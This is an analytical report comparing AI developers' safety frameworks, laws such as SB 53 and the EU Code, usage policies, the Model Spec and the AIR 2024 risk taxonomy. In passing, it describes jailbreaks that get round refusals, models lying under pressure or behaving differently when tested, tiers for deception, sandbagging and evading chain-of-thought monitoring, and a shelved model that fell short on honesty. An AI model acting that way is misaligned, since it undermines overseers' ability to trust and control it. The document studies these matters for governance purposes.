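The low CBRN rating also mixes ability with safeguards, because a model could qualify by refusing to give information it is able to provide. Microsoft's testers have to get past those refusals to learn how dangerous the model would be without them. They tune and prompt the model to bring out its full ability, which should help them do this.

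Microsoft handles most other harms through its wider AI governance programme, which includes its older Responsible AI Standard. The programme applies to every model and system that Microsoft develops or deploys, and the framework adds requirements for the most capable models. The programme's ordinary rules govern the deployment of models rated low or medium.

The division depends partly on where a harm arises. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is dangerous in any country, so Microsoft assesses that danger in the model itself. It leaves most of the risk of a discriminatory recruitment tool to the rules for particular products and uses, because whether the tool discriminates depends much more on the job, the applicants, how the employer uses it and what local law forbids. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Microsoft, gives a similar reason for separate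 frameworks in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It says that companies already manage a broad range of AI risks, but that conventional methods may not be adequate for some of them.

Microsoft tracks manipulation as a capability but says that the risk often comes from how someone deploys a model, so it also bans manipulative uses in its terms. It expects the documentation for a frontier model to include a warning for developers about remaining bias, which they may have to test for and correct in their own products.

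### Amazon: three thresholds for deployment

Amazon sets one Critical Capability Threshold in each of three domains:

- **CBRN weapons:** the model can guide a non-expert well enough that they could reliably make and deploy one.
- **Offensive cyber operations:** someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking can use the model to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them.
- **Automated AI R&D:** the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

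For the first two, Amazon counts only the help a model gives beyond what other publicly available tools provide. This baseline also rises as those tools improve, so a model could stay below the threshold because its competitors are equally dangerous.

Amazon tests each model twice. A "maximal capability evaluation" measures the most the model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" tests whether protections such as filters keep users from drawing out dangerous abilities. If a model reaches a threshold, the testers report this to the head of the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and Amazon's lawyers. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards before deployment.

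Amazon mainly promises not to deploy a model publicly without adequate safeguards. This works for weapons and cyberattacks, where the main worry is misuse by outsiders, but works poorly for automated research, which Amazon could do with a model it never releases. Amazon also promises tighter security for any model that reaches a threshold, but it sets no condition for stopping development or internal use.

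Amazon's R&D threshold is also very high. It requires full automation, whereas Anthropic's applies when the pace of AI progress doubles. A company could double its pace several times over while people still did some of the work, and Amazon has no lower threshold that would apply in that case.

Amazon's framework may now apply to fewer models. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* describes a narrower range, with work reportedly continuing on products such as Nova Forge, which customers use to develop customised models. If customised models become a larger part of the business, Amazon will depend more on another safeguard in the framework, training models so that customers can't easily undo their safety training.

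### xAI: benchmark scores as thresholds

In 2025 xAI did something most developers avoid and wrote its thresholds as benchmark scores. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. xAI (2025) issued its *Risk Management Framework* in August, and in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of 30 December, xAI (2025) set two conditions for deploying a model:

- It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
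- It had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

A company can clearly fail to meet numbers like these, and readers can compare one model's score with the next. Outsiders can also run MASK themselves, because it is public. OpenAI's standard for safeguards, "sufficiently minimize", has none of these advantages.

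But a score measures only part of the risk. For the biology and chemistry test, a simple way to see this is:

dangerous help given = dangerous requests × share answered × usefulness of each answer

xAI limited only the share answered. If its next model gave answers that were twice as useful, the amount of dangerous help would double, while the score stayed the same. The threshold measured how well the safeguards worked, whereas a capability threshold measures how dangerous the model would be without them.

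An average can also hide the most important failures. Suppose the test had 200 questions, 20 of them about the step where most would-be attackers fail. A model that refused the other 180 but answered 9 of those 20 would pass with an answer rate of 4.5 per cent, despite answering nearly half of the most dangerous questions.

A bigger problem with the honesty threshold is that the test may not measure the danger at all. ailabwatch argues in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The criticism is largely right. A model may lie under pressure without trying to escape its developers' control, and one that answers honestly on MASK might still be dangerous when given a long task and access to a company's computers. The limit was also lenient, since a model that was dishonest 49 per cent of the time would have passed. xAI also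 warned that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

Meta also uses MASK, and gives a score of at least 40 per cent as an example of what it would accept. It applies this threshold only to models that have already shown certain abilities, such as completing two-hour software tasks. If the score is the share of honest answers, Meta's threshold is even more lenient than xAI's was. But Meta treats the score as one piece of evidence in a wider assessment, which is a more sensible use of such a crude measure.

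The Future of Life Institute also objected that xAI didn't explain what safeguards would follow if a model crossed one of its thresholds. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 is clearer about this (xAI, 2026). xAI will develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it may limit some features to trusted users or government agencies. But the new version contains no numerical thresholds. xAI refers to "risk tiers" and safety margins without publishing them, so it is less clear than before when xAI would act.

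xAI's view of cyber risk also changed a great deal in six months. In December it relied on its basic refusal policy because outside tests had found its models less capable than human professionals at realistic attacks. By June it was warning that frontier models could already give meaningful help with finding targets, developing exploits and running attacks. It now also describes training against jailbreaks, moderation filters and monitoring of models in use.

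xAI's approach in December was unusual in its use of X, the social network where its model, Grok, answers people in public. xAI monitors these conversations for problems, and other users can report them. This could catch flattery or falsehoods in public replies, but someone planning an attack would be more likely to ask in private. xAI acknowledged that third-party reports are less helpful for AI than for social media because most AI use is private.

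### NVIDIA and Cohere: harms to business customers

NVIDIA and Cohere include more everyday harms in their frameworks. METR described both in December 2025, along with those of three other small or specialised developers:

| Developer | Harms covered |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and manipulation, unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code |
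| Naver | Loss of control, and misuse such as making biochemical weapons |
| G42 | Biological threats, offensive cyber operations |
| Magic | Cyberattacks, AI R&D, autonomous replication, biological weapons |

NVIDIA bases its risk categories on a model's capabilities, its intended use and its level of autonomy. A model that suggests replies for a human call-centre worker can do less harm than the same model deciding on its own who is refused a loan. A capability threshold would treat the two uses alike because the model's abilities are the same. NVIDIA's approach distinguishes between them, but it requires the developer to know how people will use a model, which is hard when customers can adapt the model to new purposes.

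This focus on use may help explain why NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination. A biased hiring manager affects the applicants to one firm, but a biased model that thousands of firms use could reject the same kinds of people at all of them. Microsoft would deal with discrimination mainly under its wider programme, while NVIDIA includes it in the same framework as weapons.

Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and its choices make sense for that market. A bank might use a model to help assess loan applicants and write software. The bank could face lawsuits if the model treated applicants unfairly, and thieves could steal customers' records if the code had security holes, so the bank would want its supplier to test for both problems. If the bank also put a chatbot on its website, it would need protection against users trying to make the chatbot produce sexual material about children.

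Many of these harms are also common enough to measure. Cohere can have its model write a thousand pieces of code and count the security flaws, but it can't measure the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic this way. Frameworks designed around malicious users could miss insecure code because the harm is unintentional.

A company prevents little catastrophic misuse by withholding its model if stronger ones are already available elsewhere. This is a reasonable argument for concentrating on customers' problems, but it holds only while the company's models remain behind the leaders. The frameworks of Cohere, NVIDIA and Naver are the only three in which METR found no capability thresholds. These companies have not published a point at which they would have to reconsider that focus as their models improve.

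### G42, Magic and Naver

G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, has a biological threshold that covers models able to help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a weapon. It also plans safeguards for biological design tools (specialised AI systems for tasks such as designing proteins), which a developer that tested only chatbots would miss.

Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, gave "illustrative" thresholds for four threats in its 2024 framework. It promised to develop detailed tests before deploying a frontier coding model. Deferring the tests is sensible for a small company whose models aren't yet dangerous, but readers of the framework can't judge them.

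The framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, covers both misuse and loss of control. METR found that the framework sets conditions for halting deployment but not development.

### Developers without a comparable framework

Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba still had no full framework in the summer of 2026. Of the four, only Mistral and Z.ai are on METR's list of companies that promised one by signing the Seoul commitments.

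The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI. xAI failed even though it has a published framework, so publishing one is not enough to pass. Z.ai and Alibaba avoided failing grades without a framework.

A company without a framework may still test its models and refuse to release a dangerous one, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell what test result would have stopped a release. The decision before release is especially important for these four developers because all of them have released models as open weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back or stop users from removing the safeguards.

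## How the frameworks differ, and what the law requires of them

The companies' frameworks have similar outlines but impose very different duties. If two developers find the same danger in their models, one may have to stop work while the other only has to keep its existing safeguards. Under European and Californian rules, large developers are now expected to have a framework and follow it, but they still write most of the thresholds themselves.

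### What the twelve frameworks have in common

In December 2025 METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that had it | Developers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
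| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |

The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all nine elements. Amazon's had eight, and Cohere's had four. The rarest element was testing that tries to draw out everything a model can do. Without it, a developer may never discover that its model has crossed a threshold. Magic and xAI set thresholds but did not say they intended to test this way.

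METR recorded whether each framework included an element, regardless of how strong it was. It credited G42, Microsoft and Google DeepMind with having conditions for halting development. But G42 must pause work on a model's capabilities if it can't reach the required security level, while Google DeepMind can continue if it judges its existing security adequate.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since replaced the versions METR read, which puts three of the counts in doubt. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 that if neither its ASL-3 safeguards nor interim measures were adequate, it would withdraw the model from customers, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It now promises to delay only in certain competitive situations. If promises limited in this way don't count, eight frameworks have conditions for halting deployment.

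The count for halting development would fall to seven, but xAI might bring it back to eight, because it now says it will develop a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. xAI also no longer publishes its thresholds, so a reader could reasonably count eight frameworks with capability thresholds instead of nine.

### Five differences side by side

The table below compares the latest version of each framework, except for xAI's, where it uses the 2025 version to show how a test score can serve as a threshold. OpenAI's row may soon be out of date, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its framework.

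| Developer | What a threshold measures | When safeguards are due | Is a halt promised? | If a competitor does less | Who decides or checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability and, for AI research, the pace of progress | ASL-3 protections now; stronger ones are mostly goals | Only in certain competitive situations | Stronger safeguards stay optional | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board, the Trust or outside reviewers |
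| OpenAI | Capability and, for AI research, the pace of progress | Before release at High; during development at Critical | Yes, at Critical, until it has specified safeguards | It may adjust its own, under conditions | Chief executive; a board committee can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Capability and, for AI research, the pace of progress | Before external release, and before some high-risk internal uses | Only if it judges the risk unacceptable | It may settle for security that matches similar models | A governance body it doesn't name |
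| Meta | Contribution to a catastrophe described in advance | Before deployment at high; before further development at critical | Yes | The halt rule has no exception for this | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Microsoft | Capability | Before deployment at high or critical | Yes, for development and deployment | The halt rule has no exception for this | Executives responsible for AI governance |
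| Amazon | Capability beyond what public tools offer | Before public deployment | For deployment only | Its weapons and cyber thresholds become harder to reach | Senior leaders |
| xAI (2025) | Test scores | Before deployment | For deployment only | The score limits stay the same | xAI, though anyone can run one of its two tests |

Capability thresholds can contain numbers too. One of Magic's illustrative thresholds is a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new zero-days. Another is a model that gives a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing power, a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Testing for either would be expensive, but readers know what result would meet the threshold.

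In every row, the developer itself makes the decision. Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside checks. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), formal external reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic can redact their copy of the report only for legal reasons, and it asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. But few reports require such a review unless the Trust requests one.

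### One finding under six frameworks

Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives meaningful help towards making a known biological weapon to someone with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree. The published thresholds lead to these results:

| Developer | Level reached | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The threshold for non-novel weapons, if the weapon could do catastrophic damage | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
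| OpenAI | High | Secure the model during development and "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked or Critical, depending on the expected harm | Get internal approval before release; at Critical, also write a safety case |
| Meta | High or critical, if the model could be a material factor in a catastrophe | Bring the risk down to moderate before deployment; at critical, show that safeguards work before developing the model further |
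| Microsoft | High | Bring the rating down to medium before deployment, or pause |
| Amazon | Possibly none | If the model reaches the threshold, tighten security and add safeguards before public deployment |

The frameworks' labels for skill levels are misleading. A science graduate whom OpenAI calls a "novice" is a "medium-skilled actor" in Microsoft's framework. Someone who equated OpenAI's "novice" with Microsoft's "low-skilled actor" would rate the model critical on Microsoft's scale when it should be high.

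Amazon's threshold is harder to reach than OpenAI's because the model must enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. If a model raised a graduate's chance of success from 2 to 6 per cent, OpenAI could count that as meaningful help and would then have to add safeguards before release. Amazon could have no duty under its framework, because a 6 per cent chance of success is not reliable.

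To determine the level from this finding, Google DeepMind would also have to estimate how many people might attempt an attack and how many victims there could be. Meta's 2025 framework describes small groups with low or moderate skills who succeed at complex laboratory work, so the testers would have to judge whether helping one graduate amounts to that.

The differences matter most if the safeguards fail. Suppose testers then find a jailbreak that reliably gets the dangerous instructions out of the model, and nobody can fix it for months. Microsoft would have to pause both development and deployment. OpenAI and Amazon would have to hold back the release but could continue developing the model. Google DeepMind's governance body could still approve a release if it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

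Anthropic expects its protections to prevent a significant increase in the risk from individuals and small teams, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. If such attackers got past the protections, Anthropic would have to keep its safeguards at least as strong as before and describe them in its Risk Reports. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it might have had to withdraw the model.

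### What a careless competitor changes

Suppose a competitor has already released a model that gives the same help, with no safeguards. Under Amazon's framework, the new model might then stay below the threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use fixed baselines, so they would keep the new model at the same level. But OpenAI could invoke its competitor clause, and Google DeepMind could be more willing to accept the remaining risk.

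Anthropic's unconditional promise to keep its ASL-3 protections is the firmest of the four in this case. A developer with weaker commitments overall can still have the strongest rule for a particular threat.

Competitors have far more influence on Anthropic's duties once a model crosses the automated R&D threshold. The policy describes two situations in which Anthropic must delay:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
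- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then reduce risk at least as much as they do, and delay until it has.

The word "all" weakens the second rule considerably. If Anthropic and three competitors reached the threshold together, and two of the competitors had excellent safeguards but the third had poor ones, the rule would not require Anthropic to delay. Anthropic separately promises to try to match better safeguards, but the policy says it would "not necessarily delay" to do so. The policy also says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

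These clauses require companies to know a great deal about each other. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Mandatory publication would help if companies disclosed enough detail about their safeguards to allow comparison.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI spells out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The relevant part covers models with "systemic risk", and developers who sign it must assess four such risks:

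- CBRN attacks and accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The Code treats self-improvement as one source of loss of control and has no separate category for automated AI research, whereas most companies with capability thresholds have a separate threshold for AI research.

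For each risk, a developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may also consider the model's propensities or estimates of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.

The developer may then develop, sell or use the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going ahead. These requirements cover more than Amazon's voluntary promise, which mainly concerns public deployment. But the developer still defines the tiers and decides what is acceptable.

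METR's sample *Safety & Security Framework* (2025) shows how a company might apply these rules. It sets capability tiers for all four risks and lists the safeguards each tier requires. If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

The rule about an unreached tier may already be causing difficulty for OpenAI. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet these legal requirements, has three tiers for cyberattacks. The third has the same wording as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra therefore appears to have reached the top tier of the governance framework as well, in which case the Code would require a fourth.

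The document also has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release may deal with this risk better than testing it beforehand. The Code requires OpenAI to publish only a summary of its framework, so the full version may include these tiers, but outsiders can't check.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe:

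- the thresholds the developer uses to identify catastrophic risks
- the safeguards it applies
- how it reviews those safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

The words "comply with" in SB 53 make the biggest difference, because a company that breaks the framework it publishes under the law can now be fined. The compliance firm Secure Privacy puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, and says a developer counts as large if its revenue is above $500 million a year. For a company just above that line, the maximum fine for a single violation would be about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so the bad publicity would probably still worry it more.

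Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic notes that developers must give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Williams and Freund find these summaries broadly similar in content to Anthropic's Risk Reports, but Anthropic publishes its reports.

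SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of the ways the law lists, such as giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. The biological finding above would qualify if the help was good enough and an attack could hurt that many people. Even then, California lets the developer choose the threshold and the safeguards.

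The laws differ more on cyberattacks. SB 53 lists attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, while the EU Code also covers models that make it easier for people to carry out attacks. An attack in which a criminal directs an AI model through every step falls under the European definition but not the Californian one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Williams and Freund include it, SB 53 and the EU AI Act among the laws that build on company frameworks.

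### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a compliance framework as well as a voluntary one. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026.

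| Developer | Document | Main risks covered | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated R&D | Threats to human survival or to the stability of global systems |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control | The definitions in the law |
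| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, among other severe harms |

An AI-assisted poisoning that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under the legal documents, but it would fall well below the scale of harm described in both voluntary frameworks. Each company's compliance framework is therefore the first place to look for how it deals with an attack of that size.

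Anthropic says its voluntary policy describes what it considers best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. This lets Anthropic try new ideas, such as Risk Reports, without rewriting a legal document. But Anthropic can also weaken a voluntary promise without necessarily changing its legal commitments. It published the compliance framework two months before it withdrew its promise to pause.

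The legal document is sometimes the more demanding one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for loss of control that cover deception and secret underperformance on tests, for which its voluntary Preparedness Framework sets no thresholds. A Tier 2 model can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, but they show what it would consider dangerous more clearly than the Preparedness Framework does.

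xAI may also have been responding to the law when it published its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* on 30 December 2025. SB 53 took effect two days later and uses almost the same name for the document it requires.

### Will the law make frameworks converge?

One argument for convergence is that frameworks will become easier to compare if every large developer has to cover the same risks, set thresholds and explain its safeguards. Companies and regulators can then see which company has the weakest rule and put pressure on it. Anthropic also argues that SB 53 stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition gets tougher.

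Some frameworks have begun to align with the EU Code. OpenAI's legal definitions of CBRN and cyber risks closely follow the Code's wording. Microsoft expanded its framework in February 2026, and it now covers all four of the Code's risks, as Google DeepMind's does. The timing doesn't prove that the law caused these additions. Google DeepMind, for example, included manipulation partly because of its own research.

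The argument that the law will only set a minimum is stronger for now. A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less, or to put its ambitious promises in a separate voluntary document. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it left developers flexibility, and said the law would formalise what it and many others already did. A law that formalises existing practice can stop the least careful companies from falling below it, but gives the others little reason to improve on it.

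Anthropic's compliance framework and voluntary policy have diverged. The company included cyberattacks and nuclear weapons in the compliance framework in December 2025, then removed both from the voluntary policy in February 2026. If other companies do the same, their compliance frameworks could become almost interchangeable while their voluntary frameworks remain as different as they are today.

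*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that transparency and slow-moving standards may not protect the public from a sudden danger, even if developers fully comply. If a developer's reports revealed an imminent catastrophe, the government would need a plan and the legal power to carry it out. The group wants any federal law to give experts in catastrophic AI risk the authority to prepare for and respond to such an event.

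## Usage policies and behaviour specifications against the AIR 2024 taxonomy

AI developers usually rely on usage policies for customers and behaviour specifications for models, rather than safety frameworks, to prevent most everyday harms. These harms include stalking, fraud, discrimination, encouragement of self-harm and lies about elections.

Usage policies and behaviour specifications cover many more kinds of harm than the frameworks do, so comparing them requires a finer classification. AIR 2024 is unusually detailed. Researchers built it by reading company and government policies line by line.

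### How companies enforce the rules

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a hundred threatening messages to a former partner. The developer can stop this at three points:

1. It has trained the model to refuse such requests.
2. If the model complies anyway, a classifier may spot the threats and block the answer.
3. If the user keeps trying, staff can act against the account.

Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or end it. The warnings appear to be new. According to ConductAtlas, the previous version went straight to restricting access. Anthropic also says that being blocked doesn't by itself mean a user has broken the policy. For example, a security researcher testing her own network might trigger a classifier, and she can apply to the Cyber Verification Program to have the safeguards adjusted.

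Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Anthropic clearly enforces its rules to some extent, but the figure is hard to interpret because it includes accounts banned for breaking other terms, such as those on which countries Anthropic serves. A future increase could also mean either more abuse or better detection.

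Anthropic commits to telling the authorities about child sexual abuse material and signs that someone may be about to abuse a child. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, a hostile account of the new policy, cites a report in The Verge that Anthropic passed a Florida woman's messages to the police in September. She is now charged with making written threats.

### Anthropic's revised usage policy

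Anthropic announced the current policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. The company had last revised its policy in August 2025, when it promised more clarity on cybersecurity and agents (*Usage policy update*, 2025).

Most of Anthropic's usage policy consists of prohibitions that apply to everyone. They are grouped under 15 headings and cover uses as varied as attacks on power grids, pro-anorexia content, fake reviews and plagiarism. A separate set of rules covers legitimate uses that could seriously affect someone's life. In 11 listed areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment, a qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the person affected must know that AI was involved.

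These rules are stricter about unfavourable recommendations than favourable ones. If Claude recommends that an insurer pay a claim in full, the insurer can usually do so without human review, but someone qualified has to check a recommendation to pay only half. In criminal justice, Anthropic bans the use of its models to make or even suggest decisions about whom to arrest, charge or release, even with human review.

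Under the policy, Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately address the potential harms. The ban on weapons software therefore doesn't establish that no government uses Claude for such work.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and its five values

OpenAI also has usage policies, which set out how it expects people to use ChatGPT and the API, which developers use to build on its models. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, quoted in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, OpenAI describes these policies as a complement to the Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an early 2025 version, OpenAI said it had tried to include every reason for refusing a request in the Spec itself.

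On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the reason: models are taking more consequential actions, and they need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what each value means:

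| Value | What OpenAI wants the model to do |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what matters to people and help them pursue it |
| Harm minimization | Respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of |
| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
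| Care | Consider the circumstances of those affected, follow social and professional norms, and do reliable work |

Few people would object to any of these, but they often conflict, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one of the new examples, which shows how OpenAI wants a model to handle a conflict. A user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means necessary. The airline's customer service says it makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user wants to pay.

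When instructions conflict, the model follows a "chain of command". OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Each principle in the Model Spec also has a level of authority. Only OpenAI can change a root-level principle. A user can override a user-level principle by asking explicitly, and context alone can override a guideline. OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide for themselves which instructions would be good for the world. It argued in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that training them to do so would put the company in the position of judging morality for everyone.

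Several of the October changes concern agents. OpenAI now explicitly asks the model to support human oversight and correction, and not to get around a restriction by handing the forbidden step to another agent. A root-level rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a test. That rule fits the Hugging Face incident, which began during a test. But thezvi finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects can be just as real. OpenAI moved its general principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now override it.

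thezvi considers the new version similar to the old one, which he thought was solid. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do when a case is difficult. In one, a model asked for news of a Supreme Court decision must not slant its answer because the user once mentioned being a committed Democrat. Hardly anyone would defend the slanted answer, so the example doesn't help much with cases where the user's preferences should make a difference.

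He also regrets that OpenAI removed or played down instructions to love humanity and be curious, which it retired as part of its detailed style guidance. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports the company's argument that a model's manner should depend on the user's language, culture and preferences. This is a good reason to drop rules about tone, but not to drop the instruction to love humanity, which isn't about tone.

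OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, as CNA reports. It is exploring new training methods to bring them closer to its principles. In one serious case, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved a month before the update, fell short on both honesty and faithfulness to human intent. The Spec is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI is aiming for than of what a customer will get.

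### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution serves the same purpose for Claude as the Model Spec does for OpenAI's models. CNA describes it as a set of written principles that guide the model and make the values behind its behaviour more transparent. thezvi describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. He thinks the October update widened this difference.

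In another of OpenAI's new examples, a user wants an email asking colleagues to change the restaurant for a meal, and she has told the model in a separate conversation that she is pregnant. Under OpenAI's rule, the model mustn't pass private information to third parties, so it should mention only dietary restrictions. A document about character would be meant to produce the same email by describing a considerate assistant, who wouldn't reveal a friend's pregnancy to her office.

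A rule is easier to check than a description of good character. A tester can search a thousand emails for the word "pregnant", for example, but two testers could disagree about whether a model met the description. A description of character is also much harder to sort into a taxonomy of harms, though it may work better in situations that nobody thought to write a rule for.

### Building AIR 2024 from policies

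Zeng and colleagues (2024) wrote *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* to give companies and governments a common vocabulary for the risks of generative AI. They started from 24 policies, whereas researchers who build taxonomies usually start from the academic literature. Sixteen of the policies came from nine developers (Anthropic, Baidu, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI), and the other eight came from the EU, the United States and China.

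To build the AIR 2024 taxonomy, the researchers read every line of each document, picked out the risks, and reworded them so that different companies' descriptions of the same risk ended up in the same category. Google, for example, banned the unlicensed practice of professions including law, medicine and accounting, while OpenAI banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. The overlap became a shared category, and accounting became a separate entry because only Google mentioned it. The researchers then grouped similar entries into broader categories, and grouped those again, until they had four levels.

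| Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System & Operational Risks | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Content Safety Risks | 5 | 17 | 79 |
| Societal Risks | 5 | 14 | 52 |
| Legal & Rights-Related Risks | 4 | 8 | 145 |
| Total | 16 | 45 | 314 |

The taxonomy is less varied than its total of 314 categories suggests. For discrimination, the researchers combined every discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race, age and caste, which produced 60 categories. They did the same for privacy, combining kinds of violation with kinds of data, which produced 72. Together, these two subjects account for 132 categories, or 42 per cent of the total. The combinations help people writing tests, who might otherwise check for racial bias and forget caste, but they don't mean that companies had thought of 132 separate dangers.

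Zeng and colleagues avoided using language models for the coding, since a model might invent a risk that wasn't in the text. However, in describing their method, they don't report how often two coders agreed. Other researchers might well have ended up with 250 or 400 level-4 categories, because the count depends on many small decisions about whether two phrases mean the same thing.

AIR 2024 excludes the policies of Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.AI because they were too general to add new categories. It also excludes frontier safety frameworks, which guide decisions about releasing a model, because it covers what companies legally forbid customers to do. It leaves out the first Model Spec, from May 2024, and other standards for how an AI system should behave.

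### What companies banned in 2024, and what they left out

Zeng and colleagues sorted the 16 company documents into 13 sets for comparison. All 13 mentioned harassment, privacy violations, particular types of sensitive data and other criminal activity. Twelve covered child sexual abuse content, sexual content for money, and celebrating other people's suffering.

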